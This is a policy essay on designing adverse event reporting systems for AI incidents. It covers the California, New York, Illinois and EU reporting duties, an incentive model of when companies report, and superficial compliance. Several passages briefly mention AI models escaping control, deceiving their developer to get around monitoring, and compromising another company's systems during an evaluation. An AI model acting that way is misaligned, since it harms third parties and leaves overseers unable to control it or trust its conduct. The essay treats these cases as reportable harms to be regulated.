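# Adverse event reporting for AI: aligning incentives and avoiding superficial compliance

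## What an adverse event reporting system is and what AI laws now require

An adverse event reporting system collects accounts of harms and close calls from the people and organisations that witnessed them, and delivers those accounts to a public body (the receiving agency) that can look for patterns and act. Governments have run such systems for decades in medicine, aviation and road safety, and several AI laws now include one. In every field, the receiving agency needs facts that only others hold, and some of them have something to lose by reporting.

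According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and neither policymakers nor the public can access it.

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to draft medication orders, and the chatbot proposes ten times the correct dose. If the patient receives that dose and is harmed, this is an adverse event, an occurrence in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If a nurse catches the error in time, it is a near miss, an occurrence that could have caused harm but did not. Most AI laws use the word incident, which here covers both. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI model to use in its own product or work, and the company that built and released the model is the developer. The hospital can search its records for similar errors, but only the developer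 can find out whether the model makes the same mistake everywhere. A regulator won't learn about the error unless one of them reports it, and the hospital may be worried about a lawsuit and the developer about its other customers.

Incidents have already gone unreported at the most advanced companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026).

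### How such a system works

Adverse event reporting comes largely from drug regulation. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing, and the next year Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. A 1962 law required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Vehicle makers came under a similar duty in 2000. In aviation, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) run a reporting system for near misses and other safety incidents. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) trace this history and argue for a similar system for AI, because many risks of general-purpose models depend on context and appear only once people use them, so even the most careful testing before release cannot find them.

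Adverse event reporting here means passive monitoring, in which the agency waits for reports and does not go out to inspect. If it receives none, it cannot tell whether nothing went wrong or nobody reported. An adverse event report also differs from the risk statements that listed companies file with financial regulators every quarter. An actual event triggers the report, so the company has less room to choose what to discuss.

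Anyone who designs such a system has to settle six things, by the account of Gailmard and colleagues:

- Reportable events, meaning which incidents someone must report and which they may. The legal test that decides this is the reporting threshold. The FDA, for instance, sorts events by how serious the outcome was, whether the effect was unexpected, and whether the drug or device caused it.
- Reportable information, and the process for sending it in.
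- Reporting entities. A reporter is any person or organisation that files a report, whether obliged to or not, so the rules have to identify both groups.
- The timeline. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to disclose a breach of personal data, and a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure uses the same figure, counted from the moment the victim becomes aware.
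- Information sharing: who receives the reports and what they do with them. The FDA opens its drug reports to the public. The aviation system releases only anonymised ones.
- Penalties and protections, which covers both the sanction for staying silent and any shield for those who speak. Pilots who report to the aviation system gain some immunity from FAA action, including suspension of their flying certificates.

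These choices constrain one another. A 24-hour deadline, for example, leaves almost no time to establish a cause, so a designer who wants both speed and explanation needs to ask for a quick report and a fuller one later. A designer who wants candid accounts of near misses also has to consider who will read them.

Reporting can be mandatory, voluntary or a hybrid of the two. AI has had voluntary reporting for some years through public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which anyone can submit to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) calls these databases a good first step but finds that they often lack the information that safety work needs. It also finds that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, with little buy-in from industry or government. Even voluntary systems that offer legal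 protection may still have missing and incomplete reports. Gailmard and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid. Core developers, who have the most technical insight into how a model fails, would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and everyone else could report whatever they saw. The FDA's programme for medical devices works roughly this way. Manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices must report, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

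They warn that even a well-meant reporting mandate may bring "limited or superficial compliance" unless the system aligns the incentives of developers, deployers, users and the public. Superficial compliance means meeting the formal requirements of a reporting duty while giving the agency little of the information the duty was meant to obtain. They propose an incentive-compatible system, in which prompt and honest reporting is the reporter's own best choice. They also argue that an overly broad or vague duty can either discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor data.

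This is a forecast, because no US state had a reporting duty for advanced AI models in force when the paper was published, and its design advice is based on 21 studies of reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety. The forecast is still reasonable because the mechanism is not specific to medicine or aviation. A company that expects to lose by reporting, but must report anyway, will try to file as little as the rule allows.

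### Learning and accountability

People disagree about how to design these systems in large part because they disagree about what the systems are for. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals: safety learning, in which people study past incidents and change their products and procedures to prevent the harm from recurring, and accountability, in which someone is held responsible for harm through penalties or corrective orders. A single system can in principle serve both, but Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, report that such systems are rare in practice because the goals often call for opposite designs. Their example is a voluntary channel, meant for learning, that sends reports straight to a regulator that can impose fines to hold people accountable. People stop reporting because they could be fined.

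The difference affects nearly all of the six choices. An agency that wants to learn needs many reports of near misses, because a near miss provides much of the same information about a fault as an accident does, without anyone getting hurt. It cares less about who was to blame, so it can hide the reporter's name. An agency that seeks accountability needs the name and evidence that will stand up in court, and it is mainly interested in events that caused harm.

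Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want to achieve both goals may have to build more than one system, such as a voluntary information-sharing scheme modeled on the FAA's and a separate channel through which citizens' complaints can trigger an audit. Separate systems duplicate work, and an incident reported to one might never reach the other. Current AI laws mostly combine the two goals in a single duty instead.

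### What the AI laws require

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in only two jurisdictions, the European Union and China. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws.

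The state laws share most of their wording. They bind frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. What these developers must report is a critical safety incident. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, gives that term four meanings:

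- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), or changing or copying them without authority, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which requires a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, after a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control;
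- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The same four meanings appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss, because the other three require harm. The hospital's tenfold overdose would probably not meet the definition, even if the patient died, unless someone could describe a bad dosing suggestion as a loss of control.

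The European Union's AI Act is broader. It covers "serious incidents", which it defines as malfunctions or other incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a single death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two articles require "providers", the Act's word for developers, to report these incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with Article 55.

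| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious physical injury is imminent | $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
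| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large frontier developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large frontier developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
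| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National law sets it; the Act's list of breaches that carry up to €15 million or 3% of turnover does not include Article 73 | Waits on the postponed high-risk rules |
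| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

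Of these five duties, only California's and Article 55's bind anyone in December 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois Act also sets 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Article 73 has no practical effect until the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed those rules to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates could change again, so a company that depends on them should check the current consolidated text.

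The event that starts the clock may matter as much as the length of the deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's clock starts on "discovering" the incident, a word the statute does not define, so a company with an unfinished internal inquiry could argue that it has not discovered anything yet. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is more specific. It starts the 72 hours at a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Because the two are joined by "or", a developer might claim whichever date is later. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which makes its deadline the hardest to put off.

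The state laws require little detail in a report. All three provide for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the official reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to give a cause, a count of people affected or a description of the fix. If it learns more afterwards, it "may" amend its report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws also do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. Article 73 of the EU Act does better here. It requires the provider to investigate, and it forbids changes to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until the provider has informed the authorities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie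 Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, says that California still has to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

Every frontier developer must report, including smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold, but these provisions set civil penalties for failing to report only for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over that line, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Under Article 55, the maximum for the same $10 billion company would be $300 million. Whether these fines outweigh what a company stands to lose by reporting depends partly on how likely it is that someone would discover the failure to report.

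The tension between learning and accountability shows in where the reports go. California sends them to its emergency services office, which sounds suited to learning and response, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the state's Attorney General "as appropriate". Illinois requires the developer to send the report directly to the Attorney General, so the first person to read a candid account may be the only official who can seek fines under the Act. None of the three statutes includes a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences for those who report promptly and honestly. All three do offer confidentiality by exempting the reports from public records requests. The states will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

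The state systems combine mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by the public, who can report critical safety incidents through the same channel. The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so a report from the public may go unread. The state laws don't require deployers to report, so the hospital in the earlier example could submit a report as a member of the public but wouldn't have to. The EU Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident, but this duty, like Article 73, won't apply until the postponed rules take effect.

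Federal law could still displace much of this. All three states let developers satisfy certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, but Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework as of September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York would still require a copy of each report sent to federal authorities, and Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would go further and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Anyone who relies on the state duties should check whether the federal bills pending in December 2026 contain a reporting duty, because a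 law that overrode the states without one could leave the United States with no general duty to report AI incidents.

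## What each party gains and loses by reporting

Comparing what a developer would lose by reporting an incident with what it would lose by keeping quiet gives a rough prediction of which it will do. A fine for not reporting, such as California's of up to $1 million, is only one of these losses, so whether it is a good reason to report depends on the others.

Reporting costs c + sL − b, where:

- c is the work of preparing and filing the report;
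- L is the legal and reputational loss the company suffers if the incident becomes known, such as lawsuits and lost customers;
- s is the share of L that still falls on a company that reports, from 0 (the report protects it completely) to 1 (the report doesn't protect it at all);
- b is whatever the company gets back for reporting, such as technical help or news of other companies' incidents.

Silence costs p(L + F) on average. Here p is the detection probability, the chance that an unreported incident comes to light anyway, and F is the penalty for not reporting. A silent company pays nothing if nobody finds out and L + F if somebody does. So it reports when

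c + sL − b < p(L + F)

In an illustrative case, filing a report costs $0.1 million, and the incident would cost the company $20 million if it became known. The report gives no protection (s = 1) and brings the company no benefit (b = 0). If the company stays silent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the incident comes out anyway, and the penalty for hiding it is $1 million. Reporting therefore costs $20.1 million, while silence has an expected cost of $2.1 million, a tenth of $21 million. A company that considers only money will stay silent.

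| Change to the case | Cost of reporting ($m) | Cost of silence ($m) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 2.1 | Stays silent |
| Penalty rises from $1m to $181m | 20.1 | 20.1 | Either |
| Share of the loss after a report falls from 1 to 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Either |
| Reporter gets back $18m | 2.1 | 2.1 | Either |
| Detection probability rises from 0.1 to 0.96 | 20.1 | 20.2 | Reports |
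| Share falls to 0.5, detection probability rises to 0.3 and penalty rises to $14m | 10.1 | 10.2 | Reports |

A penalty on its own has to exceed $181 million because the company expects to pay it only one time in ten. If the detection probability were one in two, a penalty just above $20.2 million would be enough, and at one in a hundred it would have to exceed $1.99 billion. With protection for reporters, when the filing cost and the penalty are small next to L, the share of the loss that follows a report has to be no larger than the detection probability. A company with a 10% chance of discovery therefore needs relief from about 90% of the loss. The last row of the table is the most practical because lawmakers would struggle to justify either measure alone, and moderate changes to three quantities together have the same effect as an extreme change to one.

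### Which incidents companies will report

The same arithmetic suggests that companies will report their smaller incidents. Suppose the filing cost in the example falls to $10,000, L varies, and everything else stays the same. The company would then report any incident that would cost it less than $100,000 and hide the larger ones.

Some evidence of this pattern comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers its fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that these self-reported violations were typically minor. They concerned paperwork more often, and emissions less often, than the violations that the EPA's ordinary enforcement detected. According to EPA figures in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen, 2000), 84% of the disclosed violations were administrative,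 and 16% involved the release of pollutants or the mishandling of waste. In one of the largest settlements, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to tell local authorities about batteries filled with sulfuric acid. The figures fit the prediction but don't prove it, because part of the pattern comes from the policy itself, which excludes cases of serious harm and violations that a company finds through monitoring it already has to do.

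Companies also have more reason to report incidents that would come out anyway. If a chatbot's advice kills someone, the family may sue and a journalist may write about it. But if a model deceives its own developer during internal use, which California's law can also make reportable, perhaps only a few employees will ever know. With a detection probability of one in a hundred, silence in the worked case costs just $210,000. So an agency that relies on this calculation to get companies to report will receive the fewest reports about incidents it has no other way to discover.

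Near-miss reports are even harder to collect, since nobody was hurt and nobody will complain. Suppose a near miss has a 1% chance of becoming known, which would cost the company $2 million in reputation. The expected loss from staying quiet is $20,000. Even if the law removed the whole $2 million loss for companies that report, a $100,000 filing cost would still give the company reason to stay quiet. To collect these reports, an agency needs a very short form or must offer companies something valuable in return.

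### Why an empty report can beat both choices

A company can also file a report with almost nothing in it. Suppose such a report costs $10,000, reveals nothing that would start a lawsuit, and still satisfies the legal duty. The incident still has a one-in-ten chance of coming out later, but the company no longer risks the penalty. In the worked case, the empty report's expected cost is $10,000 plus a tenth of $20 million, or $2.01 million. That is slightly less than the expected cost of staying silent and about a tenth of the cost of a candid report.

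Raising the penalty for silence to $200 million makes a candid report cheaper than silence, but an empty report is cheaper still, at $2.01 million, so the company files the empty one. A company can fall into this kind of superficial compliance without unusual bad faith. A heavy penalty leads to candour only if the agency can recognise an empty report and treats it as a failure to report.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

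The inequality describes one decision by a company that acts as a single person and cares only about money. Real companies differ from this in ways that mostly favour reporting.

A frontier developer deals with the same agency for years. If the agency catches it hiding an incident, officials may distrust everything it files afterwards, and F doesn't include that loss of trust. But a company could also hold back from reporting because it worries that an early, candid report will bring closer attention later.

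Employees may also leak. If each person who knows about an incident has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and they act independently, the chance that an outsider finds out is about 10% when ten people know and about 39% when fifty do. Large companies therefore find secrets harder to keep. But this also gives managers a reason to tell as few colleagues as possible, which makes it harder for the company to learn from its mistakes.

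The managers who decide whether to report a failure may have different interests from the company. A product manager who reports one might lose a promotion this year. If the manager hides it, the company might face the consequences in five years, when the manager works somewhere else. A law that makes reporting the better choice for the company could therefore still fail. For this reason, Angelucci and Han's economic work on corporate crime treats employees and employers as separate reporters. They observe that schemes for companies that confess often protect the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who confess are rare and have no systematic way to handle the company's own penalty.

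Some people also report because they think it is right, so fear of lawsuits does not decide everything. Friesen recounts a dispute over whether companies would check their own environmental compliance when, in their view, the results could become "a road map for prosecution". The EPA replied that such checks had spread rapidly anyway, and a study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference between states that shielded the results from courts and states that did not. This evidence is limited because it concerns looking for violations, not reporting them.

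### The economic theory behind the inequality

Economists worked out the main results on self-reporting in the 1990s. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modelled an authority that examines people at random to find out who has caused harm. Those who admit it pay a fixed sanction and avoid examination, while those who stay silent pay a larger sanction if caught. People report when the sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction for hiding multiplied by the probability of detection. This is the inequality above with filing costs and benefits set to zero, sL as the sanction for reporting and L + F as the sanction for hiding.

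Their central result is that the authority can obtain reports without weakening deterrence. For example, an authority might oversee 1,000 companies, examine a random tenth of them at $0.5 million each, and impose a $21 million sanction on any it finds has caused harm. Without self-reporting, it examines 100 companies for $50 million. If it then offers a reduced sanction of $2.1 million to any company that reports, causing harm still costs a company $2.1 million on average, so the same companies cause harm. If there are 200 of them, all 200 report, and the authority examines only a tenth of the remaining 800, for $40 million. It saves $10 million and learns of 200 harmful acts instead of about 20.

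Several other results matter to anyone who designs a reporting system:

- The sanction for hiding should be as high as the law allows. When everyone reports, nobody who caused harm actually pays it.
- Where harms differ in severity, the authority should examine those who report nothing most often, and those who admit the worst harms not at all.
- Reporters exchange a gamble for a fixed payment, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.
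- Handling reports costs money too. With a one-in-ten chance of examination, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a case.

Arun Malik independently reached similar conclusions in a 1993 paper, *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*. In Malik's model, as Friesen describes it, whether a company complies depends partly on its precautions and partly on chance (hence "stochastic"). Similarly, an AI developer can choose how much to test a model but not whether the model later suggests a tenfold overdose. Kaplow and Shavell's main results also hold when harm is a matter of chance. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit both papers with showing that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost. Friesen cites both for the finding that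 fines should not always be as large as possible, because a regulator has to leave room for a discount.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why so many people do not report. The reduction in the sanction for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the chance or size of the sanction, and some know they are unlikely to be detected. Others may not realise what they have done. In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell thought that reductions for people who confess were often modest, even where those who did not confess were far from certain to be punished.

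### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The most serious problem is that the authority in the theory controls the whole sanction, so it can offer a reporter a $2.1 million sanction instead of $21 million. An AI agency controls F and perhaps some fines within L, but courts, customers and investors determine most of the rest. California could waive its entire $1 million penalty for an honest reporter, and the $20 million loss would remain. To reduce s, lawmakers have to limit what other people can do with a report, for example by keeping it confidential or barring its use in court.

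The theory also assumes that somebody is checking. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses the probability of detection, but an AI agency that waits for reports has little influence over it. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) lists other ways in which hidden facts come out: whistleblowers, the media, watchdog groups and chance. These matter for AI too, but nobody knows how often they bring hidden facts to light. Friesen concludes that self-policing reduces the need for inspections but cannot eliminate it, because companies have no reason to check themselves without a credible threat of inspection.

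Even an inspector might be unable to prove what happened. If examinations miss half of the harmful acts, the effective detection probability in Kaplow and Shavell's formula halves, so the sanction for reporting must also halve, from $2.1 million to $1.05 million in the example. Such errors seem likely with AI, because an investigator may have to show that a model's output caused the harm, rather than a doctor's judgement or a typing mistake. Kaplow and Shavell find that errors make enforcement more expensive but increase the relative advantage of self-reporting, which is a reason to offer larger discounts rather than give up on self-reporting.

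The theory also leaves out how one company's actions affect another's chance of discovery. AI companies build similar products with similar faults, as developers found after the OpenAI incident of 2026, so one disclosure can raise the chance of discovery for everyone with the same fault. Suppose a law reduces s to 0.3, so that reporting costs $6.1 million in the worked case. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the company stays silent. If a rival's report raises that chance to one in two, silence costs $10.5 million and the company reports. An agency that gets the first report of a new kind of failure therefore has good reason to quickly ask every other developer about it.

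The effects of self-reporting also depend on how many companies are in the market. Earlier models assumed many small firms, while Rablen and Samuel model a few large ones. In their model, self-reporting still leaves society better off overall, but companies may take less care than they would without it. If an inspection costs the same whatever the size of the firm, this happens in concentrated markets, because the best policy there involves fewer inspections. If the cost grows with the size of the firm, the result reverses. The market for AI models is concentrated. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Nobody has established which cost pattern applies to AI inspections, so it is safest for an agency not to cut its inspections just because reports have started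 to arrive. Concentration also weakens anonymity, since readers may easily guess which of three companies an unnamed report describes.

Kaplow and Shavell value self-reporting mainly because it saves enforcement costs, and only mention in a footnote that early word of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage. For AI, much of the value of reporting is the information itself. Evans and colleagues include this benefit in their model, where pollution does less damage once people know about it because they can avoid the contaminated water or start cleaning it up. A company pays a charge on each unit of pollution it admits to and a penalty on each unit it hides that an audit then reveals. A higher charge discourages pollution, but it also discourages companies from admitting to it, so the best charge falls as the information becomes more valuable. If disclosure prevented all the damage, the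 best charge would be zero, and rare audits would be enough to get full disclosure.

Companies in the model can also disclose part of the truth, which is more realistic than a choice between full reporting and silence. Audits are inexact and understate pollution as often as they overstate it. The model's formula implies that a typical company admits everything only if the charge is no more than half of the expected penalty. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit and a $100 penalty per hidden unit, the expected penalty is $10, so the company leaves something out if the charge is above $5. For AI incidents, this supports a low charge for reporting wherever a warning could prevent a repeat. The drawback is weaker deterrence, because a company that expects lenient treatment has less reason to prevent the incident.

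### Developers

A developer can trace a fault across all of its customers, but it usually knows much less about the consequences. The developer of the hospital's chatbot can see that the model suggested a tenfold dose, but not what happened to the patient. Outsiders know even less about how people use these models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged only 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

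According to Gailmard and colleagues, companies that disclose incidents risk legal liability, closer scrutiny from regulators, damage to their reputation and a competitive disadvantage. The competitive disadvantage is particularly awkward because it directly penalizes developers for reporting honestly. If one developer reports 40 incidents and its rival reports four, customers can't tell whether the rival's model is safer or its lawyers are more cautious about what it reports.

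Gailmard and colleagues suggest that, in return, an agency could offer reporters pooled industry data, comparisons with other companies or technical support. Reporting might also help a developer show that it acted responsibly if someone sues. But the main safety benefit comes from fixing the fault, which doesn't require a report. A developer that discovers the dosing error can correct the model without telling anyone. It avoids further harm to its own customers and keeps L to itself, while other developers learn nothing. Without protection, developers therefore often have the least reason to report, even though they have the most useful knowledge.

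### Deployers

The hospital has the patient's record, the nurse's account and an understanding of how staff used the chatbot, all of which the developer lacks. It can't tell whether the model or its own settings caused the error, and it may not want to find out, because companies that adapt a general-purpose model can introduce new faults. If the hospital reports the error to the government, the patient's lawyer might ask for the report.

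The hospital mainly wants the error to stop, and the quickest way to stop it is to tell the developer privately. This gives the hospital most of the benefit of reporting with little of the loss. The developer would probably also prefer a private complaint to a public one. Both can therefore act responsibly towards each other without the agency learning of the error.

Insurance affects a company's incentive to report. If an insurer covered 80% of the $20 million loss in the worked case, however the incident became known, the company's own loss would fall to $4 million and the penalty needed to make it report would drop from $181 million to $37 million. But Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor price it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. A deployer that doesn't know whether it is covered must assume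 that it could bear the whole loss. It may also fear that reporting will raise its premium or lead to an exclusion next year.

### Users

A user sees the conversation itself, which may include things that neither the developer nor the deployer would think to look for. But the user often can't tell whether an answer was wrong and almost never knows whether other people received the same one.

Most users have no duty to report, so they face no penalty for staying silent, and nobody will blame them if the incident comes out. The inequality is therefore simpler for them, and they report only if what they get back is worth more than the effort plus any embarrassment about what they had asked the chatbot. A person who lost $50 because of bad advice is unlikely to spend an hour on a government form that won't return the money. Someone with a serious injury has a strong reason to see a lawyer, but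 a lawsuit doesn't necessarily produce a report. Users who were breaking the rules when something went wrong have good reason to say nothing.

Unlike most users, independent researchers look for faults deliberately and gain professionally from finding them, but they also risk losing their access. Bommasani and colleagues quote earlier research that found companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this work. The threat of a ban makes reporting riskier for the users whose reports would probably be the most detailed.

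### The wider public

AI systems also harm people who never use them. Gailmard and colleagues mention lawsuits alleging that AI led insurers to wrongly refuse to pay for critical care and helped fix prices in rental markets. A tenant whose rent goes up may not know that software was involved. People can't report an AI incident if they don't know that AI played a part, so they depend on someone else to tell them.

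Journalists, academics and campaigners partly fill this gap. Along with ordinary citizens, they are often the first to identify harms from technology, as Bommasani and colleagues note. They benefit from the publicity that companies fear, which helps to explain why the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come mostly from civil society. This incentive also means that voluntary databases over-represent harms that are newsworthy and visible to outsiders, so they can't replace reports from inside companies.

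### Free riders and shared risks

The public as a whole gains the most from incident reports, but each person gains very little from any one report. Companies have a similar problem, which economists call the free-rider problem. The company that reports an incident bears the burden of reporting it, while everyone can learn from the report, including companies that never report anything.

Suppose that ten companies each have one incident a year, with the costs in the worked case, and that each published report saves every other company $3 million. A company saves nothing from its own report, because it already learned the lesson from the incident. If all ten report, each saves $27 million from the other nine reports and pays $20.1 million, for a net gain of $6.9 million. If none reports, each loses $2.1 million on average. If one company stays silent while the other nine report, it still saves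 $27 million and loses only $2.1 million on average, for a net gain of $24.9 million. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the others do, so all ten stay silent and end up worse off than if all had reported.

One solution is to share the lessons only with companies that contribute. This could work for industry comparisons and detailed statistics, but it would be hard to defend for an urgent warning, because the customers of a company that doesn't report deserve protection too. Another is to give the job to an insurer that covers all ten companies. Because it pays for all their accidents, it would benefit from each lesson ten times over. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice and used them to improve practice. By their account, this helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance more widely available. They also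 warn that some of the shared infrastructure for AI insurance is a public good, so insurers may also be tempted to wait for one another.

The problem is milder for what Bommasani and colleagues call "common interest risks", which reporters share an interest in reporting. They note evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, for instance for adverse reactions to vaccines, but argue that reporting systems may work better for common interest risks. Techniques for getting around a model's safeguards are an example, because a technique that works on one company's model often works on many others. A developer that reports one may benefit when its competitors reply with what they know. Theft of a model is similar, because the developer is a victim as well as a possible culprit, so L is smaller, and the government may be able to help catch the thief, so b is larger.

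Companies have much less shared interest in reporting when their own products harm outsiders. A developer gains little by telling its rivals that its model gave dangerous medical advice, and an insurer gains nothing by announcing that its software wrongly refused claims. A system that depends on goodwill will therefore collect many reports of attacks on AI companies and few of harm caused by them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest safe harbours or other incentives as an alternative way to make reporting effective. These incentives, along with inspections and penalties, are most needed for harm that companies cause.

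## What superficial compliance looks like in existing mandates

An empty report was the cheapest choice in the worked case, but a company that wants to reveal little can also stay silent, report late, leave out the useful detail, place the event in a milder category or send the same standard text every time. Suppose the hospital's patient dies of the tenfold overdose, and a law requires the developer to report the death within 15 days. For each option, the table shows what the agency would see, why a company might choose it, and how an honest company could do the same thing by accident.

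| Form | What the agency sees | Why a company might choose it | How it can happen innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Nothing, just as if the model had worked | Discovery is unlikely, or its lawyers have found a reading of the law that excludes the event | Nobody connected the death to the model |
| Late report | A full account, six months after the death | It can settle with the family before officials start asking questions | The logging system failed, or staff waited until they were sure of the cause |
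| Report without useful detail | A line stating that an output fell short of expectations and the company has fixed it | A lawsuit can't be built on it | The company doesn't know any more yet |
| Milder category | A malfunction that injured nobody | It gets a longer deadline and less attention | The patient was still alive when the company filed |
| Boilerplate | The same paragraph as in its last 30 reports | Lawyers have to approve only one text | A small team uses a template to save time |

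The table includes silence because a company that decides the duty doesn't apply to it can report nothing and still consider itself compliant. Companies may also over-report defensively, sending the agency many trivial reports so that nobody can accuse them of leaving something out.

### Why vague laws produce paperwork

Sociologists and legal scholars described this behaviour long before anyone proposed incident reporting for AI. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when American employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and similar structures in response to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left it largely unclear what employers had to do. Edelman argues that a vague law lets organisations decide for themselves what compliance means, and that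 they start with things outsiders can see. An office or a policy shows good intentions to courts and employees, while managers can go on hiring and promoting much as before.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec applied a similar idea to corporate crime. American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme. Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and that many may be mostly window dressing. A court can easily check that a company has a code of conduct and a training course, but not whether they have any effect, so a company can get lenient treatment by paying for these visible parts and leaving out the rest.

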